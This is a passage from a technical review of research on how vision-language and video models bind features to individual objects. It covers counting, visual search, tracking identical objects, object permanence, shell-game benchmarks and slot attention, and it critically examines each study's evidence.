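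The researchers then measured how closely the similarities among a model's activations followed the distances among the objects. In low-variety images, accuracy was lower and the match was weaker, both at the words describing the objects, where the model retrieves identifiers, and at the final token, where it selects one.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a retrieval head scores four objects against "red square", giving one point for the right colour and one for the right shape, and softmax converts the scores into attention weights. If no other object is red or square, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the target receives 71% of the attention. If the others are a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the target's share falls to 53%. The head would retrieve a blend of several positions. Feng and Steinhardt found that language models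 confuse pairs whose identifiers are nearly the same, and blended position identifiers could cause similar confusion.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found attention of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their search images contained a target and 49 other objects, of which about a third shared its colour, a third its shape, and a third neither. Among the non-targets, attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. In images of single objects, the model's activations for two objects were moderately similar if they shared one feature. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable features, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination had its own code. Reusable features let a model represent new combinations, but they also make a red circle a partial match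 for "red square".

To test whether weak identifiers cause the errors, Assouel and colleagues averaged the selection heads' output over successful high-variety trials, separately for each grid position. They then inserted the average for the missing object's position into low-variety trials.

| Model | High variety | Low variety | Low variety, identifiers inserted | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
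| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, so poor identifiers probably cause some of the errors. But half or more of the gap remained, even though the inserted vector indicated where the missing object was. Assouel and colleagues conclude that binding errors can be "traced directly" to failures of the mechanism, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

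Several things could explain the rest. Heads that the researchers did not change may still have contained the wrong identifier, or the feature retrieval heads may have copied from the wrong patches despite having the right one. The prompt for a low-variety image also mentions both colours and both shapes before the model answers, which could interfere with its choice of words. Information loss through pooling is a less likely cause, because these models receive patch tokens and not just a summary vector. The experiment also lacks a control that uses averages from successful low-variety trials. Such a control would show whether high-variety identifiers are better or whether averaging just removes noise.

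### Colours from the car next door

In photographs of similar objects, a model can't rely on shape or category to find the right one. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images with rows of three to six objects of one kind, such as cars, bottles or people, and wrote 9,580 questions about the objects' colours (for people, the colour of their upper clothing). Some questions give a position and ask for the colour, and others give a colour and ask for the position. The rest ask for the colour of an object's neighbour or whether a statement such as "the middle car is red" is true.

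The researchers call a wrong answer a misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the row, and out-of-set if it matches nothing in the row.

| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Out-of-set | Misbindings from an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% | 78.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 7.1% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 77.0% |
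| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 84.6% |

Xu and colleagues take the last column as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. The preference for neighbours is smaller than it looks, because most of the rows contain only three objects. A model that picked one of the other objects at random would pick a neighbour with average probability 2/n in a row of n objects, or 67% in a row of three. Averaged over all 1,773 objects, this probability is about 60%, so the models exceed chance by roughly 17 to 25 percentage points.

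The questions about neighbours may account for some of this excess. If a model is asked about the car to the right of the red car and answers "red", it has only repeated a word from the question, but its answer counts as an adjacent misbinding.

Some misbindings may also be ordinary mistakes about colour. For 4,261 of the questions, the researchers cropped the image to the target object plus a narrow margin and asked for its colour. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, and MiniCPM-V's from 21.8% to 11.2%, so neighbouring objects probably caused many of these two models' errors. But the rate hardly changed for InternVL3, and it rose from 7.2% to 9.0% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 8.9% to 10.0% for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

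A crop contains at most fragments of the neighbours, so the model has little to copy from. More likely, the model calls a navy bottle black, for example, and another bottle in the original row happens to be black. If this happens as often in the full images, it could account for most of the misbindings in the two commercial models. The comparison is rough, because cropping also changes the object's size and the wording of the question. Still, Gemini's accuracy was about 71.5% with or without the neighbours, which suggests they were not its main difficulty.

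The four kinds of code predict different sources for the wrong colour.

| Kind of code | Likely source of a wrong colour | Effect of moving the objects further apart |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The nearest object in the picture | Fewer errors |
| Relative-order | The next object in the row | No change |
| Object | No preference for neighbours | No change |
| Category | Any object of the kind, equally often | No change |

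A category code alone can't explain the results. A model that encoded only which colours of car were in the picture would correctly answer about 30% of questions about a position or a neighbour, but these models scored between 48% and 74%. The excess of adjacent errors, if it is real, supports a location code or a relative-order code, because neighbours have similar codes in both. An object code would produce adjacent errors only if the model misplaced the boundaries between touching objects.

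Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distance only by order in the row, so their results can't separate location from relative order. Comparing rows with narrow and wide gaps would help distinguish the two.

### How a model might count

Counting requires at least three steps. The model has to separate the items by working out which patches belong to each one. It then has to count each item exactly once, so it needs some record of which items it has already counted. Finally, it has to turn the tally into a number word.

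People who count a large group usually keep track of what they have counted by moving their attention or a finger. A model that answers in a single pass can't go step by step, but it could use the order of its tokens. In the language backbone, each image token can attend only to earlier ones, so the token for the third apple could encode that two apples came before it, and the last apple's token would contain the total.

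Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a running count in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Using activation patching on repeated words and objects, they showed that individual tokens and visual features contain information about an item's place in the count, which can transfer to another context. This count is a relative-order code because it depends on what comes earlier, not on which apple is being counted. Small counts appeared in lower layers than large ones. If larger counts need more layers, a network of fixed depth would eventually run out of layers, which might contribute to the decline in accuracy.

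*Counting Circuits* groups attention heads by their role in counting. Some find the relevant objects, some carry information from the image to the text, and some combine it into a count. A fourth group responds to difficulty or to whether the objects are present.

Assouel and colleagues tested whether the heads that handle position identifiers also matter for counting. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B images of three to eight coloured shapes and switched off attention heads ranked by their importance for position identifiers. Accuracy fell to 0% when they switched off the top 250 of 2,560 heads, but stayed near 70% when they switched off the bottom 500. But they had prompted the model to list every object before giving the total, and the top heads include those that retrieve colours and shapes. Switching these off may have prevented the model from describing the objects at all, so the test doesn't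 show that the top heads do the counting.

### Where counting fails

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the last step, turning a quantity into a number word. They first trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in images of Go boards. The model counted perfectly within those ranges, but its accuracy on images dropped to 0% at 50 stones. It often answered 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer.

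The same model could still judge whether an image and a string of characters contained equal numbers of items. Its accuracy was above 70% for much of the range from 50 to 99, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had some information about quantities that it could not name. This is convincing evidence that the small model failed at naming, but its training almost guaranteed that failure, because no training image was paired with a number above 49.

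The researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones among white ones. Accuracy fell once there were more than five black stones and approached zero at 15, even though they prompted the model to reason step by step. To find out whether the vision encoder had detected the stones, they trained a probe to predict whether each image token contained a black stone, then added up its outputs. The total differed from the true number by less than 0.1 on average, and the probe remained more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the backbone.

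This result shows that the information for each place survives, but not that the model has separated or counted the stones. Every stone filled exactly one token, so the researchers had already separated the stones, and they also added them up outside the model. The probe would need only a location code for "black stone here", which Qwen3-VL could have without ever computing a total.

The errors also don't clearly suggest that the fault lies in the last step, translating the total into words. Qwen3-VL's answers were widely scattered around the right number. If the model had an exact total and only translated it wrongly, we might expect more systematic errors, such as always giving the same wrong word for the same number. Wide scatter is at least as consistent with an inexact tally.

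El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes to read the total number of objects from the last text token of four models. The images showed one to nine objects on a white background. Most types of probe recovered the true number with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100%) above 80%, and scores were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL2-1B's own answers were right only 24 to 30% of the time on the same kind of image.

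The total, or something close to it, therefore seems to reach the point where the model produces its answer. But all the objects were about the same size, so a probe could estimate their number from the non-white area of the picture, even if the model did not represent them as separate items. Varying the sizes so that six objects sometimes cover less of the picture than three would rule this out.

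The researchers also steered InternVL2-1B by adding the probe's direction for the right number minus its direction for the model's answer. On the most varied images, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions did not help. Because the researchers used the right answer to choose the direction, the experiment shows that the direction can change the number word, but it does not show that the model had computed the right number itself.

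This evidence mostly suggests that the models do detect the objects, at least in simple pictures where they don't overlap. The error arises either in collecting the separate detections or in naming the total, and experiments on released models don't yet show which. Familiar subjects can cause another kind of error. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how prior knowledge harms counting. For instance, a model may count four legs on a five-legged dog because dogs normally have four, and better binding would not necessarily correct that.

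### How well recent models count

Recent open models are much better than older ones at counting small groups. The table gives the accuracy that El-Shangiti and colleagues measured for one to nine objects. For the last column, whenever a probe predicted that Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked again.

| Objects | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, with second attempts |
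|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour and shape | 39.7% | 69.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Different colours, same shape | 39.9% | 71.9% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Same colour, different shapes | 43.0% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 77.5% |
| Different colours and shapes | 34.6% | 71.5% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Photographs | 51.3% | 72.9% | 79.9% | 88.6% |

Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 that identical objects were the hardest for their tested models to count, but they are among the easiest for Qwen3-VL-8B. Interference between shared features can't explain the Qwen3-VL-8B result, because it predicts the most errors for identical objects. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to make more errors when the shapes differ, perhaps because it less reliably identifies what counts as one object.

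Second attempts helped in every row. Some of the gain comes from telling the model it was wrong, which rules out one number, but asking again after every answer worked about as well for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first answer therefore did not use everything the model could get from the image.

These scores depend heavily on the pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly counted up to nine identical objects on a white background about 91% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B struggled with as few as six black stones on a crowded board. Both are open models, and none of these counting studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

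### Pointing to one object at a time

Some models, such as Molmo-7B, avoid counting everything in a single pass by writing down the coordinates of each object before giving the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined whether Molmo-7B's attention also moves from object to object. In layer 19, the centre of attention closely matched the coordinates the model was writing, although nobody had directly trained the attention to do this. When they replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. This effect was also strongest in layer 19.

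These replacements also show how the model tracks its progress through a count. Molmo normally counts objects in a fixed order. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, it continued from there and never returned to the ones it had skipped. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, it counted that object again, then continued from the furthest point it had reached.

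Molmo therefore doesn't seem to mark each object as counted or uncounted. If it did, it would have gone back for the skipped ones. All the results fit a simpler rule, in which Molmo continues with the object after the furthest one it has reached so far. To follow this rule, it only needs to keep track of its place in an ordered scan. It may even get that place from the text, because it can attend to the coordinates it has already written.

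To measure the benefit of pointing first, the researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B either to point before answering or to answer directly. The training images contained 6 to 10 objects, and both versions learned the task. On test images with 11 to 15 objects, the pointing version still did well, while the direct version fell to 0%.

The direct version scored 0% partly because it never had to answer with a number above ten during training, much like Pang and colleagues' small model at 50 stones. The pointing version numbers the coordinates as it writes them, so after the eleventh pair it only has to copy "11" into its answer.

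Numbering alone doesn't explain the advantage, though. A version that numbered and described the objects but replaced the coordinates with dots performed less well, as did a version that described each object before giving its coordinates. Selecting a place before reading the features therefore seems to matter.

Pointing also helped with visual search. After training on images with a single target, only the pointing version still worked when there were more targets, although more targets should make the task easier. It also attended much less to objects that shared one feature with the target. This supports the view that overlapping features cause errors when a model searches the whole image at once. But on photographs, both versions had difficulty even with numbers from the training range.

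The success of pointing implies that the image tokens contain enough information to count simple objects, and that the model can use that information one location at a time. It doesn't show which step fails without pointing, because pointing helps the model separate the items, track which ones it has counted and record the tally.

### Drawing lines on the image

Changing the image can also help a model keep track of its position in it, without any training. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, dividing it into four numbered strips, and told the model to scan them in order. On flat synthetic images of 10 to 20 objects, average counting accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8% in GPT-4o, from 8.5% to 10.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 6.3% to 19.1% in Llama 4 and from 5.8% to 40.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The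 lines also improved visual search, and they report that instructions without the lines were not enough.

Qwen2.5-VL's large gain is suspicious, because it varies so much with the number of objects.

| Number of objects | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with lines | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 18% | 41% |
| 12 | 12% | 40% | 1% | 45% |
| 14 | 1% | 34% | 1% | 13% |
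| 16 | 3% | 39% | 1% | 59% |
| 18 | 1% | 29% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 13% | 26% | 14% | 77% |

With lines, Qwen2.5-VL does best with 12, 16 and 20 objects, all multiples of four. A model that assumed the same number of objects in each of the four strips would produce this pattern without counting every object. GPT-4o improves at every number and shows no such pattern, so its results are better evidence that the lines help with counting itself.

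The lines could help in two ways. Twelve objects in four strips average three per strip, a number that even the models of 2024 could count reliably. The strips also give the model fixed landmarks, so it is less likely to skip an object or count it twice. In both explanations, the problem comes from handling many objects at once, not from recognising them. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by adding landmarks at the edge of the picture without dividing up the objects.

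The lines made much less difference on photographs. GPT-4o improved from 29.8% to 35.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL fell slightly, from 18.9% to 17.3%. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in size, and a line may cut through several of them, so even a model that tracks its position perfectly would still have to separate the objects.

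## Whether a feature follows an object that moves

Moving an object can show whether a feature belongs to the object or to its location. Researchers have rarely moved an object while recording a single feature, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments on attention heads, tracking and hidden objects.

### The movement test

The test compares two pictures that differ only in where one object is. The researcher records A, the set of patches on which a feature is active, then moves the object to patches where the feature was inactive and records the new set, B. If O is the set of patches that the object now covers, two overlaps summarise the result:

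follow = |B ∩ O| / |B ∪ O|

stay = |B ∩ A| / |B ∪ A|

In an invented example, a car covers 12 patches, and a feature is active on 10 of them and on 2 patches of road. After the car moves six columns to the right, the feature is active on 11 patches, with 9 on the car, 1 in A, and 1 elsewhere. The first overlap is 9 / (11 + 12 − 9) = 0.64, close to the feature's overlap with the car before the move (10/14 = 0.71). The second overlap is 1 / (11 + 12 − 1) = 0.05, so the feature has followed the car. A pure location code would score near 0 on the first measure and near 1 on the second.

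Features for "red", "wheel" or "leftmost object" would also follow the car, so the test needs controls. The table shows where a feature that was first active on the only car in the picture should be active under each kind of code.

| Change | Location | Relative-order | Category | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car moves right | Vacated place | Car | Car | Car |
| The car moves right and a boat enters the vacated place | Boat | Boat | Car | Car |
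| The car moves right and an identical car enters the vacated place | New car | New car | Both cars | Original car |
| Only the background shifts | Car | Car | Car | Car |

One control is not enough, because a feature can mix the codes. A feature for "the leftmost car" is unaffected by the boat, as a category code would be, but switches to the identical car, as a relative-order code would. The identical-car control also requires video. The background control shows how much of a change comes from the surroundings, since moving an object always alters them at both ends of its path.

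The object should also move by a whole number of patches. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found an early feature for L-shaped corners that responds only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid. If patches are 14 pixels wide, moving the object 84 pixels preserves the alignment, but moving it 91 pixels could stop this feature from responding and make it look like a location code.

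No published study appears to have put a single feature through all of these steps.

### Position detectors and features for object parts

Researchers often look for single features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a token x from a few items in a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is one feature, and training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

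Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people outside the field found these features easier to interpret than the models' original units. In the supervised model, early features mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and lines, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. One feature in layer 5, for example, is active on the foreheads of various animals.

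They also found position detectors. In early layers, these respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole grid. In deeper layers their activity is more spread out, probably because attention mixes information from different places.

Features become more like category codes with depth. The forehead feature would presumably be active on each of two identical horses, so its activity could not distinguish them. The images that activate it most don't show how much it depends on location, because photographers tend to centre animals and foreheads tend to be near the top of them. Pasting the same horse into each corner of the same field in turn would test this.

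The position detectors have been tested better, at least in models that add a position vector to each patch. Mannes and colleagues selected row and column features by where they are most active, a screen that a feature for sky might also pass. But when they exchanged these features with those of the same patch in another photograph, accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.7 points. It should have fallen further if the features had contained much about the content of a photograph. The large losses came from moving the features to other patches of the same photograph, which reverses the movement test by moving the position signal while the object stays in place. In one case, this changed the model's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug, although the pixels were unchanged.

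Removing such features does not remove all position information. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a token perfectly, and when Mannes and colleagues added back the part it had missed, a probe could again find a patch's exact position 57 to 93% of the time. Rotary models lack such features, and reconstruction alone distorted their spatial structure. Separating position features cleanly from object features is therefore much less likely to work in DINOv3 or Qwen2-VL, which are rotary models.

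DINOv2 uses learned position vectors. According to Pawlowsky and colleagues, an earlier study found that the two-dimensional layout of these vectors persists across the model's layers. DINOv2 also has clear category features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for features that respond to broad concepts, such as "vehicle", which includes "car" and "boat". At the strictest threshold, the study found 479 such features among 491,520 sparse autoencoder features, 6 among the same number of random vectors, and none among the model's 61,440 original units. A feature for all vehicles should follow a moving car, but it would follow any other vehicle equally well.

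The closest experiments in vision-language models change the layout around an object or patch its position information, but they don't track any one feature as the object moves. They found identifiers that depend mostly on an object's relative position.

### An attention head that follows a moved zebra

In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues moved one of the identical zebras and measured the attention of one DINOv2 head, rather than a feature. The moved zebra's address (the average position that its patches attend to) moved with it, while the stationary zebra's address barely changed. The experiment includes two of the controls that a movement test needs, an identical object that stays still and an unchanged background.

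The researchers also worked out much of how the head produces an address. They averaged the keys at each place in the grid over many images, which reduces the influence of what the images show. A quadratic function of row and column explains 91% of how this average key varies. The dot product of a patch's query with that function gives each place a score,

F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc,

where r is the row, c is the column and the five coefficients depend on the query. With the linear terms alone, the score would always be highest at an edge of the picture. The squared terms allow a peak anywhere. Along one row with r = 0, for example, a negative δ puts the peak at c = −β/(2δ), so different queries can select different columns. Patches of one zebra have similar coefficients, and their attention lands in the same region.

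Changing this part of the query redirected the head to another individual object. When the researchers grouped patches by their coefficients, the groups matched the individual objects of a category with a score of 0.615, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Groups based on the model's final-layer features scored 0.289.

The head recomputes these coordinates for every picture, so two identical zebras that swapped places would also swap coordinates. The result therefore rules out a code tied to fixed patches but does not show that the model gives each object a lasting identity.

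In these heads, queries and keys distinguish individuals best, while the values, which contain the information that attention passes on, preserve category best. A head may therefore use location to select the right zebra and then pass on information that is mostly about zebras in general.

### Single features in video

Researchers can follow a feature from frame to frame in video. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 6,144 features on DINOv2 and on VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. The features flickered, so one for a hand pushing something might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. The average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for DINOv2's activations but 0.277 for the features.

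The researchers attribute the flicker to the TopK step, because a tiny change in the input can alter which 64 features it keeps. They reduced the flicker by training the autoencoder to use similar features at the same patch in consecutive frames. The best version reached a correlation of 0.462.

But both the measure and the remedy use fixed patches. If a hand moves one patch to the right, a feature that tracks the hand perfectly should switch off at the old patch and on at the new one, which looks like flicker. A location code, by contrast, satisfies the new training goal perfectly. Dokme and Vishwanath chose fixed patches to avoid adding outside information about motion, and most clips in their main dataset come from stationary cameras. Comparing the patches along an object's path would show whether the features are unstable or are following moving objects.

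*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) applies a larger autoencoder, with 16,384 features, to a model that processes whole video clips. Each clip gives 8,192 tokens, each covering one patch over two frames, so researchers could compare a feature's activity with an object's mask over time. The study looks for changes in objects' state rather than their identity, so a feature for "opening" might follow a door only while it opens.

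### Matching objects across frames

A common test of tracking starts with the correct outlines of objects in the first frame. For each later patch, the method finds the most similar patches in earlier frames, usually within a limited distance, and combines their labels. The label of patch i is y(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j)y(j), where A(i, j) is the similarity between patches i and j. *DINOv3* (2025) uses this method to carry the labels of individual objects through a video. *Image Diffusion Models Exhibit Emergent Temporal Propagation in Videos* (2025) does the same with the self-attention of an image generator that was not trained on video.

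A model can succeed on ordinary videos without an object code. If there is only one dog, features for "dog" are enough to find it in every frame. But when two identical dogs cross paths, a model that processes each frame separately cannot keep track of which dog is which.

In *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether features follow moving objects, using 30 simulated videos of two identical balls moving independently and 28 real videos of objects that look alike. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

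| Source of features | Ordinary videos | Similar objects | Identical balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo (trained on images) | 63.4% | 48.5% | 51.6% |
| DIFT (image generator) | 72.7% | 59.8% | 52.7% |
| Spa-then-Temp (trained on video) | 71.1% | 59.2% | 44.0% |
| SMTC (trained on video) | 69.4% | 57.2% | 64.7% |
| TED (video and image generators) | 74.4% | 65.1% | 87.2% |

The first four methods process each frame separately during tracking, even those trained on video. Most of the 17 methods compared scored around 50% on the identical balls, which the researchers regard as chance because the balls are the same size. TED, their own method, gets some of its features from a video generator that processes up to 16 frames together. It scored only slightly higher than DIFT on ordinary videos but far higher on the identical balls, which suggests that ordinary tracking scores mostly measure how well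 features match by appearance.

The useful features come from an early stage of generation, when the input is mostly noise. To rebuild a video from heavy noise, a generator has to get the large-scale motion right before it adds details of appearance. On the identical balls, TED worked best when it used only the video features, at a noise level that almost erased appearance.

In one clip, two deer swap places and each deer's features remain distinct from the other's, which is close to how an object code would behave. But the deer walk in opposite directions, so a feature for "moving left" would also follow one of them. Checking whether the features remain distinct after both objects cross and stop would help separate identity from current motion.

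### Objects that go out of sight

An object code that depends on visible patches is lost when something covers the object. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether video models still represent the covered object in some other way. The main model tested was V-JEPA 2, which has an encoder for the visible parts of a video and a predictor that estimates the encoder's features for the hidden parts.

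The test used pairs of rendered videos that are identical until a moving ball enters a hidden region, where it either continues along its path or vanishes. The model received everything outside the hidden region, and its prediction for that region was compared with the features of the two versions. For one model size, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none about 0.27 seconds later. Results were better for a stationary ball, at 41% on average, but copying the features from the last visible frames would have given 97 to 98%.

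When a box closed over a ball and moved away, a probe on the encoder's tokens for the box detected the ball at least 91% of the time for the next 3.5 seconds. The same probe detected the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs half a second after the box closed. The encoder's score does not show that the encoder maintains a memory of the ball, because it processes all the frames in the window together, including those from before the box closed.

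The result also depends on how much of the picture is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid a strip of the picture throughout the clip and 90% of the rest, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the same size of model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two sizes still lost track of it. When most of the frame is visible, the predictor seems to fill in the hidden strip from the area right around it, which shows an empty background.

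Some models retain an object's last visible position instead of its path. The researchers trained the predictor further on natural videos in which a region disappeared partway through and stayed hidden. After this training, it retained a moving ball for 1.1 seconds. But when they added a third version, in which the ball stops where it was last visible, the prediction after 0.8 seconds was closest to that version in 77% of scenes and to the version where the ball kept moving in 18%.

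Cosmos, a model from NVIDIA that predicts the next part of a video, shows a similar pattern. It predicted a ball in a box that had stayed still for one or two seconds, but not in a box that had moved. Both results are consistent with a memory tied to a location. An object code should move with the box, which is visible throughout.

Training can produce the missing behaviour. After 3,000 training steps on synthetic videos of balls in boxes, V-JEPA 2's predictor predicted the ball in the moving box every time, and it never or almost never predicted one in controls where the box held no ball. But in the original test, which had no box, it kept predicting the ball for more than a second even when later frames showed that the ball was gone. It seems to have learned that hidden balls persist, but not to revise that prediction when the evidence changes.

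All of these tests concern whether a ball is present, which a category code can represent. To test whether a model represents an individual object, researchers could hide two distinguishable objects in identical boxes, swap the boxes and check which object the model predicts is in each.

### When identical objects change places

The shell game tests whether a viewer can follow a ball hidden under one of several identical cups as the cups are swapped. Liu and Lee (2026) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that if the cups look different, a model can match the right cup's appearance at the beginning and end without following it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on an existing set of filmed cup games. It scored 31%, about chance, after the researchers removed clips with visual clues, clips without swaps and games that did not have three cups.

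Their own benchmark uses three identical cups or cards, which swap places five times in about 12 seconds. In March 2026, every general-purpose model they tested scored near chance. Most were almost perfect with no swaps, but accuracy fell sharply after one swap.

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in November that newer models can solve the short games if they reason in text first. The table gives the models' accuracy with three cups. The videos show the cups moving continuously, while the image sequences show each swap as a separate picture.

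| Model | Video, 5 swaps | Video, 16 swaps | Images, 10 swaps | Images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 32% | 34.0% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 84% | 78% | 99.0% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 96% | 34% | 97.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 100% | 37% | 91.6% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 91% | 99.6% | 99% |

GPT-6 Sol does better with 50 separate pictures than with 16 swaps in a video, so at least some of its remaining errors come from perceiving the motion rather than from keeping track of the swaps.

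Liu and Lee give a theoretical reason why direct answers are difficult. Each swap reorders the cups, and the final answer depends on all the reorderings in sequence. They prove that for five or more identical objects, this problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class that most theorists think is smaller, so it should fail when the sequence is long enough. The proof does not cover three cups, and it can't explain why models failed after one swap, which is more likely a failure of perception.

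Ye and colleagues found the limit inside a trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and used probes to find the first layer from which they could read the ball's position after each swap. That layer was one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and after ten swaps no attention layers were left. They then built RecurrentVLM from the same model. Each of its attention layers computes the keys and values for past frames from the layer's output, whereas an ordinary model computes them from the layer's input. A layer can therefore use its earlier result to process the next swap, and the number of updates can grow with the length of the video.

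After training, the ball's position was readable after the fourth attention layer with 94 to 96% accuracy on average throughout games of 100 swaps. Probes within that layer showed that the current swap was readable at the layer's input, attention added the ball's previous position, and the rest of the layer computed the new one. When the researchers copied the stored keys and values from one game into another, 98% of later answers switched to match the source game.

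RecurrentVLM follows one of several identical cups, which is instance tracking. The probes reveal a place (left, middle or right) that the model updates after each swap, but no marker that travels with the cup. Models that reason in text may work similarly when they write down where the ball is. A model can therefore track an object with a location or relative-order code instead of an object code, if it updates the code correctly. With three fixed places, the experiment cannot distinguish absolute location from relative order.

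Recurrence lowered the score on a general test of video understanding, from 78.5% for the ordinary fine-tuned model to 76.7% for RecurrentVLM. RecurrentVLM was better at questions about the state of things after an action but worse at recalling the order of events, as if the latest state had overwritten earlier ones.

### Vectors for time

To follow an object, a model needs to connect the object's position with the time it was there. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang and colleagues looked for time vectors the same way they had looked for position vectors. They made eight-frame videos in which rendered objects appear at different times. Averaging over many objects again left mainly the effect of when an object appears.

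The vectors for early frames were closer to the model's activation for "before", and those for later frames to its activation for "after". Adding these vectors at an object's word in questions about real videos pushed LLaVA-Video's answers in the corresponding direction. The researchers also reversed the order of frames and copied activations from the reversed run into the original one. Copying the activations at the object words had the largest effect in the middle layers, as it did for position, though the results were noisier.

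They extracted similar vectors from VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 encodes time explicitly in its rotary positions, while the other two models receive a text description of the video's length and number of frames. Time vectors therefore do not require an explicit code for time.

A time vector works like a location code, but it encodes when an object appears instead of where. It can mark that the dog appeared before the cat, and it could distinguish two identical dogs that appear at different moments. It doesn't link the dog on the left in frame 1 to the dog on the right in frame 8. To do that, the model would have to combine time and position vectors into a path and keep the paths of similar objects separate. Kang and colleagues did not test this. The nearest extension of their work would be to show the model a video in which two identical dogs cross, then ask where one of them was earlier.

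### Models with built-in slots

Some models have a fixed set of vectors, called slots, for representing separate objects. In Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, the slots compete for the patches. If kᵢ is the key of patch i and qⱼ is the query of slot j, the slot's share of the patch is

aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ/√D) / Σₗ exp(kᵢ·qₗ/√D),

where the sum runs over all the slots and D is the length of a query. Ordinary attention divides each query's attention among the patches, so two queries can both concentrate on the same car. Here, each patch is divided among the slots, so one slot can gain a patch only at the expense of the others. If a patch has scaled scores of 3 for one slot and 1 for another, for instance, they receive 88% and 12% of it. Each slot then takes a weighted average of its patches, uses it to update its own vector, and competes again. After a few rounds,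 a slot usually covers one object or a piece of background.

The slots start as random draws from the same distribution, so no slot is reserved for a category or a place. Two identical cars can end up in different slots only because their patches also encode position. If the model drew new slots for each video frame, a car could be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next.

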